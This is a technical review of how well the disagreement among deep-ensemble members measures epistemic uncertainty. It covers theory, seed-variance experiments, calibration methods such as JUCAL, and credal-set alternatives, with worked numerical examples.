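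Very wide neural networks can behave almost as if they were linear in their weights. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) describes the trained network in this limit as a kernel regression, a standard way of interpolating between examples, shifted by the function that the network computed before training. The order of the examples and the training time no longer matter, so the random initial function is the only remaining source of variation between seeds. It corresponds to the surviving b in the two-dimensional example. At ordinary widths, training also changes the features that the network computes, so the formula may not hold.

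### Why the wrong scale need not harm detection

The inflation theorem implies that, under the Gaussian prior, the ensemble's variance is wrong by the same factor for every query. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change their order, and AUROC depends only on that order. An ensemble that understates every variance a hundredfold would therefore have the same AUROC for out-of-distribution detection as the exact posterior variance. Its risk–coverage curve would also be the same, and so would its FPR at 95, which uses a threshold set from the scores themselves. The error would matter with a fixed threshold, such as "decline whenever the variance exceeds 0.5".

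This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Young states, and it holds only in that linear setting. Even there it depends on details:

- **Noise in the labels.** Suppose that the label of the training input (1, 0) has a noise variance of 1 and that τ is also 1. The posterior variance is then 2 for the query (2, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). The ensemble gives 0 and α², which is the opposite order, because its members all fit the noisy label exactly.
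- **A prior with different scales for different weights.** Suppose that there are three weights, the training input is (1, 0, 0), and the prior variance is 1 for the second weight and 9 for the third. The posterior variances for the queries (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are 4 and 9. If all the starting weights have the same scale, the ensemble gives 4α² and α².
- **The softmax.** In a linear classifier, part of the starting weights also survives training, because the gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the training inputs too. But the disagreement score is not proportional to the variance of the outputs. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the network's two outputs. If two members give differences of −1 and 1 for one input and 1 and 5 for another, the disagreement scores are 0.111 and 0.090. Tripling each member's distance from the average changes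 the differences to −3 and 3 for one input and −3 and 9 for the other. The scores become 0.502 and 0.596, so the order reverses.

Ranking inputs in the same order as the exact posterior variance doesn't guarantee good detection either. The query (5, 0) is far from the training input but lies in its span, so its variance is zero under both methods. The training data determine a linear model's prediction there, even if the query came from a different source.

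The inflation theorem therefore gives more reason to doubt the disagreement score's value in nats than its ranking of inputs. Only experiments can show whether that ranking holds in a real network.

### Random features: disagreement as sensitivity to width

A *random-feature model* is one step closer to a real network. It has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies ensembles of these models in regression. Each member draws its own hidden weights and has more hidden units than there are training examples. Its output weights are the ones with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the examples exactly.

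Dern and colleagues split each member's prediction into the prediction of an infinitely wide model and an error that depends on the features the member randomly drew. They prove that this error averages to zero. An infinite ensemble therefore makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model, and the variance among members is the expected squared difference between one member and that model. This variance measures how much a prediction would change if the network were wider, and it does not include the infinitely wide model's own errors.

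For one kind of random feature, the variance does have a Bayesian interpretation. If the features are Gaussian, then with D features and N training examples:

ensemble variance at x = r²(x) · C / (D − N − 1)

Here r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a prior directly on functions, and C depends on the training data but not on x. The factor is again the same for every query, so the ensemble variance ranks inputs in the same order as the Gaussian process variance. Its scale is again arbitrary. With 6 training examples, increasing the number of features from 200 to 400 roughly halves the ensemble variance, although the training data and r² stay the same.

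The argument from ranking fails for more realistic features. A common hidden unit is the ReLU, which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs have only a few dimensions, a unit's values at the training points can determine its weights and thus its value at the query, so the multiplier of r²(x) varies between queries. Dern and colleagues plotted both quantities for ReLU features with 6 training points and 200 features, and found that they differed substantially across the input range. Both must be zero at the training points, so the differences lie away from those points, where a detector is needed. They did not measure how much the differences would reduce AUROC.

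The proof assumes only that extreme feature values are rare and that the features can fit any set of labels. Exact ReLU units violate the second condition, although arbitrarily close smooth approximations satisfy it. The larger gap between the theorem and practice is that real networks also train their hidden layers.

To check whether the main result carries over, Dern and colleagues trained ordinary networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices. Ensembles made predictions similar to those of a single large network once their members had more weights than there were training examples, and the two had about the same error for the same total number of weights. Contrary to the theory, two large ensembles with different seeds resembled each other more than two large single networks did. They suspect this is because large networks are less stable to train, but they did not investigate.

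Their result differs from that of Huang and colleagues, in which differences between seeds survive at infinite width, because the two concern different sources of randomness. The output weights in a random-feature model effectively start from zero, so a member has no random initial function, and the differences between random features average out as the network grows. In the limit that Huang and colleagues describe, each network starts from a random function, which training does not erase everywhere. How much very wide networks disagree therefore depends on how they are initialised.

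### The frequentist account

Jain and Bates give the most developed theoretical defence of seed disagreement. They start from mutual information and show what it comes to when there are many training examples. For n examples and classes k:

mutual information ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k, and σₖ²/n is approximately the variance of the estimated probability over different training sets of size n. This variance is a frequentist quantity, since it describes how the estimate would vary if one collected the data again. For a bent coin with probability of heads p, both σ² terms are p(1 − p), and the formula reduces to 1/(2n). After 100 tosses the mutual information is about 0.005 nats, whatever the coin's bias, unless it always lands on the same side.

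The *bootstrap* simulates collecting the data again by retraining the model many times, each time giving new random weights to the training examples. Jain and Bates draw the weights so that every example keeps some influence, unlike in bagging. They apply the formula for the disagreement score to the retrained models and prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true mutual information approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

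Retrained networks differ both because the examples have different weights and because the seeds differ. Jain and Bates therefore train several seeds on each reweighted dataset and split the estimate in two:

bootstrap estimate = resampling part + seed part

The seed part is the disagreement among seeds on the same reweighted dataset, averaged over the datasets. The resampling part is the disagreement between datasets after averaging over seeds. Suppose a class gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 from two seeds on one reweighted dataset, and 0.7 and 0.3 on another. The averages for the two datasets are 0.7 and 0.5, so the resampling part is 0.021 nats. The seed part is 0.092 nats, and the total is 0.113 nats.

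A deep ensemble's disagreement score is the seed part computed on the original data instead of reweighted data. Across four image and text datasets, the resampling part averaged 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part, and the ensemble's scores ranked inputs much as the seed part did. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of a provably correct estimate.

This argument is weak because the theorem assumes that one set of parameters is the true one, that enough data would identify it, and that training finds the parameters that fit the data best. If these assumptions held, different seeds trained on the same dataset would reach practically the same parameters. The seed part would then be negligible compared with the mutual information, and the resampling part would make up nearly the whole estimate. In the opening illustration, the bootstrap matches the exact posterior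 for a logistic regression with two parameters. The seed doesn't affect the fit of such a model, so an ensemble that varied only the seed would give an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

In the deep networks, the seed part was larger than the resampling part, which suggests that these networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore can't justify treating the seed part as most of the true mutual information. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions about the parameters are tenuous for deep networks and that the result may not apply when data are scarce. The larger seed part is still an empirical finding, and it is compatible with the inflation theorem, in which seeds can cause any amount of variation.

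They also advise that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. A larger ensemble makes the *averaged* prediction depend less on the seeds. But the disagreement score rises slightly, on average, with more members, and the extra members add no information about the inputs.

### Different weights, same predictions

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) examines why the assumption of one true set of parameters fails. Statisticians call parameters *identifiable* if enough data would determine their values. A neural network's weights are not identifiable, because many sets of weights compute the same function.

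Networks with different weights can compute the same function, partly because the order of the hidden units does not matter. Swapping two units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of five units has 120 equivalent arrangements. A network with more units than it needs can also divide the same function among them in different ways. For example, a ReLU unit with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2 contributes 4x for positive x. Two units with input and output weights of 1.41 contribute 2x each, which also adds up to 4x. The split can be uneven, with one unit using weights of 1.90 to contribute 3.6x and the other using weights of 0.63 to contribute 0.4x. The sum of the squared weights is 8 in all three cases, so weight decay does not favour any of them.

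For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Rügamer proves that these splits leave the posterior over the weights spread out even with infinite data. The function can still be fully known, in which case every set of weights under the posterior gives the same prediction. In simulations with up to 16,384 examples from a known network with five hidden units, the predictions converged to the truth as the number of examples grew, but the variance of the weights stayed constant. That variance vanished only when Rügamer looked at one arrangement of the units at a time.

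A deep ensemble can match the posterior in this setting if the network has exactly the right number of units and unlimited data. The posterior then gives equal probability to every arrangement of one solution, and members trained from different seeds are equally likely to end up in each. But the members then make identical predictions, so there is no epistemic uncertainty about the label left to measure. The match therefore doesn't support relying on the ensemble's disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

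Rügamer counts the variation in the weights as epistemic uncertainty, which makes sense for interpreting or compressing a network by looking at its weights. This variation is irrelevant to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the disagreement score ignores it because the score compares predictions. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, which have further equivalences that Rügamer leaves open.

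Young describes Rügamer's setting as the dual of the two-region example. In Rügamer's setting, the predictions are known but the weights remain uncertain, whereas in Young's example the prediction itself remains uncertain.

### Ensembles built to sample the posterior

Changing the training procedure can bring ensemble members closer to being draws from the posterior. In the simplest case, one weight w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation y equals w plus noise of variance 1. The posterior then has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Members of an ordinary ensemble minimise (w − y)², so they all end at y, with no variance between them. With weight decay, they minimise (w − y)² + w² and all end at y/2, again with no variance.

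Suppose instead that each member draws its own w₀ from the prior and its own noise ε with variance 1, and then minimises

(w − y − ε)² + (w − w₀)²

The minimum is at (y + ε + w₀)/2. Across members this has mean y/2 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, which exactly match the posterior. Unlike in an ordinary ensemble, each member fits slightly different labels, and a penalty pulls it toward its own random draw instead of toward zero. The same construction is exact for any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

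Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer applied this idea to neural networks in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They add a fixed random network to each ensemble member and train only the rest of the member to fit the data. The trained part can compensate for the random part near the training examples, but elsewhere the random part keeps the members different. Young interprets the inflation theorem as complementing this work by showing that, without anchoring or a starting distribution that matches the prior, the variation that survives training has an arbitrary scale. For nonlinear networks, there are reasons to use anchoring as an approximation, but it does not guarantee exact draws from the posterior.

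D'Angelo and Fortuin, in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles Are Bayesian* (2021), train the ensemble members together and add a term to each update that pushes them apart. They show that the ensemble moves toward the posterior in an idealised limit with many members. They consider repulsion between the members' weights and between the functions the members compute. Rügamer's result suggests a reason to prefer repulsion between functions, since members can move far apart in their weights just by rearranging or splitting hidden units, without disagreeing any more in their predictions.

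Both methods still require choosing a prior. In the two-dimensional example, an ensemble that sampled the posterior correctly would have a variance of τ² at the query (0, 1). The training example at (1, 0) constrains only the first weight, so repeating it any number of times would not show whether τ is the right scale for the second weight.

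## Experiments that isolate the sources of disagreement

The proofs concern linear models, random features and other simplified networks. To isolate the sources of disagreement in ordinary networks, researchers vary one at a time. The simplest experiment keeps the data, architecture and training settings fixed and changes only the seed.

### Why different seeds give different functions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why networks that differ only in their seeds make good ensembles. They suspected that training can end in many *modes*, meaning solutions that fit the data about equally well but compute different functions. If so, methods that sample weights around one trained network would miss most of this variety, because they stay within one mode.

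Fort and colleagues studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, checkpoints from one training run made similar predictions, while the final networks from different seeds made quite different ones. The researchers also sampled new networks around a trained one, for example by moving its weights in random directions or by fitting a Gaussian to the weights from the last training steps. These samples could have very different weights from the original network, but they made similar predictions.

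The difference was large on unfamiliar inputs. The table shows how much networks trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed on photographs of house numbers, measured as the disagreement score multiplied by the number of networks.

| Source of the networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Different seeds | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one trained network | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 0.153 |
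| Gaussian around one network, with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian around one network, with independent weights | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues also connected two independently trained networks by a curved path through weight space along which accuracy stayed nearly constant, but predictions on individual images changed. Many functions are therefore consistent with the training data, and training from different random seeds finds more of them than local sampling does. This supports using disagreement between seeds as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't show that seeds produce each function as often as sampling from a Bayesian posterior would. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) still describes the sampling of different modes as the common explanation for the success of deep ensembles.

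A seed controls both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Fort and colleagues found that the initial weights mattered more, although the order had a larger effect at high learning rates than at low ones. Jordan (2023) recounts conflicting findings from other researchers in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. One group found that fixing the order made no difference, and another found that the order mattered more than the initial weights. Summers and Dinneen (2021) then showed that changing a single bit of the initial weights produced as much variation as changing the whole seed. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on the length of training.

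The single-bit result also limits how far Young's inflation theorem applies. In the linear model, disagreement comes from the part of the random starting weights that training leaves unchanged, so changing one bit would barely change a prediction. Training an ordinary network amplifies tiny differences, so much of its seed disagreement comes from this instability rather than from unchanged starting weights.

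### What 60,000 identical training runs have in common

Jordan measured this variation on a much larger scale by training a small residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

The best runs scored highest mostly by chance. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and chose the quarter of the runs that were most accurate on one half. On the other half, these runs were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average. Jordan estimates that with unlimited test images, the accuracy of different runs would have a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points.

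Runs with nearly equal accuracy made different mistakes, and these were almost independent across images. For example, one image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If errors on the two images were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of the runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

Jordan explains the variation by a property called *class-wise calibration*. If 30–40% of the runs classify certain images as cats, then about 30–40% of those images really are cats. For a problem with two classes, the link to variance takes only a few steps:

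1. Suppose that a share q of the runs call an image positive. Under class-wise calibration, a share q of such images are positive.
2. If the image is positive, a random run is wrong with probability 1 − q. If it is negative, a random run is wrong with probability q. The average error rate on such images is therefore 2q(1 − q).
3. Whatever the true label, the variance of the error between runs is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate.
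4. With n test images and independent errors, the variance of a run's test error is the average error rate divided by 2n.

With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 5%, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Jordan turned CIFAR-10 into 511 different two-class problems by grouping its classes, and the formula predicted the variation with an R² of 0.996.

The formula shows that calibrated runs must disagree if they make errors, but it does not explain why the runs are calibrated or identify the kind of uncertainty. If the runs are calibrated and 35% of them vote for "cat", the image may be ambiguous even to people, or it may be a clear picture of an unusual cat.

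The runs' accuracy varied more on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy. It was 0.034 percentage points on the usual validation images but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the same classes. Some runs really were better than others on sketches, and their errors were no longer close to independent, for reasons Jordan did not identify.

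### Can disagreement predict the error rate?

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that two networks trained from different seeds disagree on about as many test inputs as one of them gets wrong. Disagreement could therefore be used to estimate test error without labels. They also proved that the two rates are equal, on average, if the ensemble satisfies a condition weaker than class-wise calibration.

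For example, suppose 70% of runs choose class A for an image and 30% choose class B. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the ensemble is calibrated, the label is A for 70% of such images, and a random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that this disagreement rate does not measure epistemic uncertainty. They showed that it depends only on the averaged prediction p̄:

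disagreement rate = 1 − Σₖ p̄ₖ²

Two labels drawn at random from the output of a single network that gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would disagree at the same rate. The theorem therefore holds for any calibrated classifier, with or without an ensemble. The disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty, as does the entropy of the averaged prediction.

The disagreement *score* differs from this rate because it subtracts the entropy of each member. Jiang and colleagues gave each network one vote, for its most probable class. A single vote has zero entropy, so a disagreement score computed from the votes would subtract nothing and count all of the uncertainty as epistemic. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.51 for an ambiguous image and another gives it 0.49, they can vote differently even though their predictions are almost the same.

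Kirsch and Gal also tested whether the calibration condition holds where people would want to use it. They trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet images of the same classes. Calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on ImageNet and on PACS, a dataset with several styles of image. Checking calibration also requires labels, which could be used to measure the error rate directly.

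Their experiment still confirmed part of the original finding, since test error increased almost linearly with the disagreement rate even where calibration was poor. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the empirical relationship is real but that the calibration theorem doesn't explain it. Jordan's explanation has the same problem, because his formula assumes class-wise calibration.

### Changing the data as well as the seed

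Seeds are only one reason why a trained network could have turned out differently. Huang, Lam and Zhang call the variation between seeds *procedural* variability and the variation between possible datasets *data* variability. These correspond to the seed and resampling parts of Jain and Bates's estimate. For a network that predicts a number, the two variances add up:

total variance = average variance between seeds on one dataset + variance between datasets after averaging over seeds

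A deep ensemble estimates only the variance between seeds. To see how much it misses, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, used a problem in which they could generate as many new datasets as they wanted. The inputs x lie between 0 and 1, and the outputs are

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with variance x⁴

The curve is hard to learn but almost noise-free below about x = 0.4, and simple but noisy above it. Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks with different seeds on each, then compared the variance of these 200 networks with that of an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The ensemble underestimated the total variance because it captured only the procedural part, which comes from differences in training such as the seed. Bootstrapped ensembles, which also resample the data, still underestimated it.

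This is compatible with Jain and Bates's finding that the seed part was larger, because the smaller part can still be a substantial share of the total. Their bootstrap estimates may also understate the data part, because resampling a dataset can't produce examples it never contained.

Another problem with using the seed part to judge a very large ensemble's prediction is that it measures error that averaging has already removed. Suppose that, for some input, the average prediction over all datasets and seeds has a squared error of 0.04, the variance between datasets is 0.02, and the variance between seeds is 0.03. The expected squared error of a single network, not counting noise in the outputs, is their sum, 0.09. A very large ensemble averages out the differences between seeds, so its expected squared error is 0.06. Its members still disagree by 0.03, the same amount by which averaging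 reduced the error.

Disagreement could indicate where the remaining error is high if inputs with large variation between seeds also tend to have large errors of other kinds, but this is an empirical relationship between different quantities. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. In the decomposition, the variance between seeds is a lower bound on the expected squared error of a single network, but not on the error of the ensemble, which could be close to zero while its members disagree widely.

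### Mistakes that all members share

The squared error of 0.04 in this example is *bias*, a mistake that remains after averaging over all seeds and datasets. Ensemble members share the same architecture, regularisation and usually data, so they can all make the same mistake, and training more members won't reveal it.

In the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, regularisation stopped the networks from learning the difficult part of the curve, below x = 0.4. The ensemble members agreed on a wrong curve there, so the epistemic estimate was low. The aleatoric estimate was too high, even though the data had almost no noise.

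The aleatoric estimate was too high because each network learns to predict the noise variance by fitting it to its training errors. Suppose the true mean output is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and every member predicts a mean of 0. The variance that best fits the data is then 1.01, of which 1 comes from the error in the mean. Because the members agree, the ensemble's epistemic estimate is 0 and its aleatoric estimate is 1.01.

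The entropy formula for classifiers has the same weakness. If the label in some region is always positive but every member gives that label a probability of 0.6, the average member entropy is 0.673 nats and the disagreement score is zero. The formula therefore counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric, although the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

Jiménez and colleagues count bias as epistemic because better knowledge of the problem could remove it. Someone who defines epistemic uncertainty as mutual information might instead call the model misspecified. On either view, disagreement does not reveal the error. Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, but held-out data can reveal bias only where someone has collected labels.

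### Do the two estimates separate?

If the entropy formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty, its two terms should not simply rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* for twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including a deep ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

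Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is expected. Ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a network has fewer chances to learn about them, and they may have high uncertainty of both kinds. To estimate how much correlation this could explain, Mucsányi and colleagues used a version of ImageNet in which several people had labelled each image. They took the entropy of the human labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and compared it with the models' epistemic estimates, using a related decomposition. The rank correlation was at most 0.45, so they attributed the much higher correlations between the models' two estimates to a failure of the formulas.

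However, 0.45 is probably too low a ceiling. A few labels per image give only a rough measure of ambiguity, and many images have exactly the same label entropy. Both problems reduce any correlation with label entropy. When Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well uncertainty estimates predicted human disagreement, almost all methods had rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46, even with the best-performing score for each method. The epistemic estimates of some models therefore matched human disagreement about as well as scores chosen for that purpose. This is further evidence that the epistemic estimates respond to ambiguity, but it also means that human labels are a poor guide to how much correlation is inevitable.

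The arithmetic of the formula also contributes to the correlation. Neither term can exceed the total uncertainty, so both are small for confidently classified images and can be large for difficult ones. Among images with the same total uncertainty, the correlation would be −1, because the terms add up to a constant. A high correlation over all images means that total uncertainty varies much more than the way the formula divides it. The division could still be informative among images of similar difficulty.

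In practice, the high correlation means that ranking images by disagreement will often give nearly the same order as ranking them by average member entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues separated the two kinds of uncertainty much better by using a different method for each. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty from the output of a single network and epistemic uncertainty with the *Mahalanobis* method, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The rank correlation between the two estimates was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score also detected corrupted images while being nearly unrelated to human disagreement. This matters because two unrelated random numbers would also have a low correlation. However, the Mahalanobis method had the advantage of being the only one tuned on examples of the corruptions used in the test.

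These networks were trained on all of ImageNet, so they may have had little epistemic uncertainty left to measure. But the correlations did not fall much when Mucsányi and colleagues added epistemic uncertainty artificially. They cite a follow-up by de Jong and colleagues (2024) that trains on fewer examples. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues again found the two terms entangled in ensembles trained on small images.

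### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

Comparing networks of different sizes also tests the estimate. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found epistemic collapse, in which the estimates shrank as networks grew, even when training data were limited. One might expect the opposite, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same training data, so its possible predictions for unfamiliar inputs could vary more.

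Kirsch (2025), as summarised by Christensen and colleagues, proposed an explanation: a large network may act as an ensemble of smaller ones. If each member of an ensemble is the average of ten independently trained networks, the variance between members is a tenth of the variance between the original networks, even though the data have not changed. A wide network may similarly average over its own parts, so that networks from different seeds differ less. Kirsch's experiments with ensembles of ensembles and with wider networks were consistent with this explanation, as is the random-feature theory of Dern and colleagues, in which disagreement measures sensitivity to width.

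Larger networks could also disagree less because they have learned more from the same data. Christensen and colleagues compared networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters and found that the larger ones were more accurate and better at detecting classes left out of training, even though their disagreement scores were lower. So smaller scores can still rank inputs well. But a score of 0.05 nats from a large network and 0.10 nats from a small one would not show that the small one has learned half as much, because internal averaging would produce the same difference.

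### Rescaling the two parts

If the scale of disagreement depends on the size of the network and on how it was trained, one response is to adjust it afterwards. The usual correction, *temperature scaling*, divides a network's outputs before the softmax by a constant, which makes all predictions more or less confident. *JUCAL* uses two constants instead. If fₘ is the vector of outputs of member m before the softmax and f̄ is the average over the members, the calibrated prediction is:

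p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁ )

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, which mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ moves the members' outputs closer together or further apart without changing their average. The table shows the averaged probability of the positive class in two cases, each with two members. Each member's number is its output for the positive class minus its output for the negative class.

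| Constants | Members at 1 and 5 | Members both at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1 (no change) | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| c₁ = 2, c₂ = 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Raising the temperature makes both predictions less confident, while doubling c₂ affects only the prediction on which the members disagree. Adjusting c₂ separately may be necessary if an ensemble is underconfident near the training data and overconfident far from them, since a single temperature can't correct both errors.

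JUCAL chooses the pair of constants that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. On six text-classification tasks, it reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. It also needed up to 20% fewer classes, on average, to include the true label at a given rate. In some cases, five members calibrated with JUCAL did better than 50 members with temperature scaling. These are the best results rather than averages, and the paper is labelled a preliminary version.

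The gains suggest that disagreement, once scaled correctly, helps to identify which predictions should be less confident. If disagreement were unrelated to errors, spreading the members further apart would reduce confidence in the wrong places, and a small c₂ would fit the held-out data best. The gains don't show that c₂ is right for unfamiliar inputs, because the held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data. The method assumes that the same constant also works in regions without labels.

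### Is seed disagreement only optimisation noise?

Wang and colleagues object that seed disagreement mainly reflects sensitivity to the starting point. They are largely right about the cause, since changing one bit can be enough to make members differ. But the amount of disagreement is not random across inputs. In Jordan's experiment, the runs disagreed on some images and not others, and the split in their votes matched the frequency of the labels. Optimisation produces the differences, but the data and the architecture influence which inputs they appear on.

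Another of Jordan's experiments gives a reason to doubt that disagreement reveals a *lack of data*. Jordan weakened the CIFAR-10 training in two ways. One version used only 20% of the training images. The other used all of them but left out *data augmentation*, the random flips, shifts and masks that slightly change each image every time it is used. Both reduced the average accuracy of a single network to 87.5%, but the variance in accuracy between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation.

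Averaging many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation and to 89.8% with less data, which removed about 30% of the individual networks' errors in the first case but only 18% in the second. Compared with removing augmentation, training on fewer images left more errors that averaging over seeds could not remove and produced less variation between runs. A measure of missing data should show the opposite pattern, although this comparison used only one dataset and measured accuracy instead of the disagreement score.

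## Predictions as sets of probabilities

The disagreement score treats the members of an ensemble as equally weighted draws from a distribution over possible predictions. A *credal set* is a convex set of probability distributions that all count as plausible predictions for the same input, with no weights assigned to them. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. A larger set represents more epistemic uncertainty. Levi developed the idea in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), and Zaffalon applied it to classification in *The Naive Credal Classifier* (2002).

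### The case for sets, and a Bayesian reply

A uniform distribution over θ, a coin's probability of heads, can represent both the knowledge that the mint makes every bias equally often and complete ignorance of the bias. Someone who knows nothing can instead use a credal set that specifies only that θ lies between 0 and 1.

A uniform distribution over θ is also not neutral about θ², the probability of two heads in a row. Someone who knows nothing about θ knows nothing about θ² either, but no distribution is uniform over both. A uniform distribution over θ implies a 71% chance that θ² is below one half, while a uniform distribution over θ² implies 50%. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* that a distribution always adds assumptions beyond the distinction between plausible and implausible models.

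A Bayesian can reply that sets of probabilities also require assumptions. Suppose a coin lands heads in 6 of 10 tosses. A uniform prior gives a probability of 7/12 that the next toss is heads. Someone who allows every possible prior must still allow every estimate between 0 and 1, because some prior produces each of them. To learn anything from the tosses, they must exclude priors that the tosses would barely change. If they allow only beta priors worth two imaginary tosses, divided in any proportion between heads and tails, the estimate lies between 6/12 and 8/12. With ten imaginary tosses, it lies between 6/20 and 16/20. The analyst has to choose the number of imaginary tosses, because the data do not determine it.

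Sets also leave some decisions open. If one treatment works half the time and another works between 30% and 80% of the time, the set doesn't determine which is better. A Bayesian would average over the second treatment's possible success rates and choose the treatment with the higher average. A defender of sets would say that the evidence doesn't rank the treatments, and that choosing between them requires a further rule, such as picking the one with the better worst case.

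Bayesian model averaging combines classifiers that use different features, and it needs a prior probability for each classifier. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) replaces the single prior distribution over classifiers with a set of them, called a credal set, so weak prior beliefs lead to an interval of probabilities for each class.

The philosophical case for sets does not transfer easily to a deep ensemble. A learner who follows it starts with a large set of distributions and narrows it as evidence arrives, whereas a set built from five trained networks contains only their five predictions. If all five networks make the same prediction for an unfamiliar input, the set contains a single distribution, which represents complete knowledge of the label probabilities.

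### Two sets from three members

Suppose that an ensemble has three members and three classes:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.802 |
| Member B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.943 |
| Member C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.898 |
| Lowest value | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Highest value | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The *box credal set* contains every distribution that gives each class a probability between the lowest and highest values for that class in the table. The *convex hull* contains only the weighted averages of the three members' predictions. The hull always lies inside the box, and with two classes they are the same interval.

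With three classes, the box and the hull can differ. The distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) satisfies all the bounds, so it is in the box. It is not in the hull, because only member B gives class 1 a probability as low as 0.5. Any weighted average of the members that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 must therefore put all its weight on B, which gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

Most credal methods for neural networks score a set by its *entropy gap*, the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. The highest entropy is the measure of total uncertainty, the lowest is the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and the gap is the measure of epistemic uncertainty. For the box, the calculation goes as follows:

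1. To find the highest entropy, choose a level c and move each class probability as close to c as its interval allows, with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here c is 0.25. Class 1 cannot go below 0.5, and the other two classes take 0.25 each. The entropy of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) is 1.040 nats.
2. Entropy is concave, so its lowest value is at a corner of the set. The box has five corners, and the lowest entropy among them is 0.802, at member A.
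3. The gap is 1.040 − 0.802 = 0.238 nats.

In the hull, the lowest entropy is also 0.802. The highest is 0.998, at a mixture of members B and C close to (0.544, 0.268, 0.188), so the gap is about 0.196. The disagreement score for the same three members is much smaller, at 0.064, because it compares averages, while the entropy gap compares extremes. In the box, one of those extremes is a distribution that no member or mixture of members produces.

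### Box or hull, and how many members

Wang and colleagues compared the two sets using CreDRO, an ensemble whose members are trained for different shifts in the data. With 20 members trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images as the OOD inputs, AUROC was 92.5% for the box and 92.3% for the hull. The FPR at 95, with OOD as the positive class, was 27.6% for both. The box had the higher AUROC on all five OOD datasets and at all four ensemble sizes, but never by more than one percentage point.

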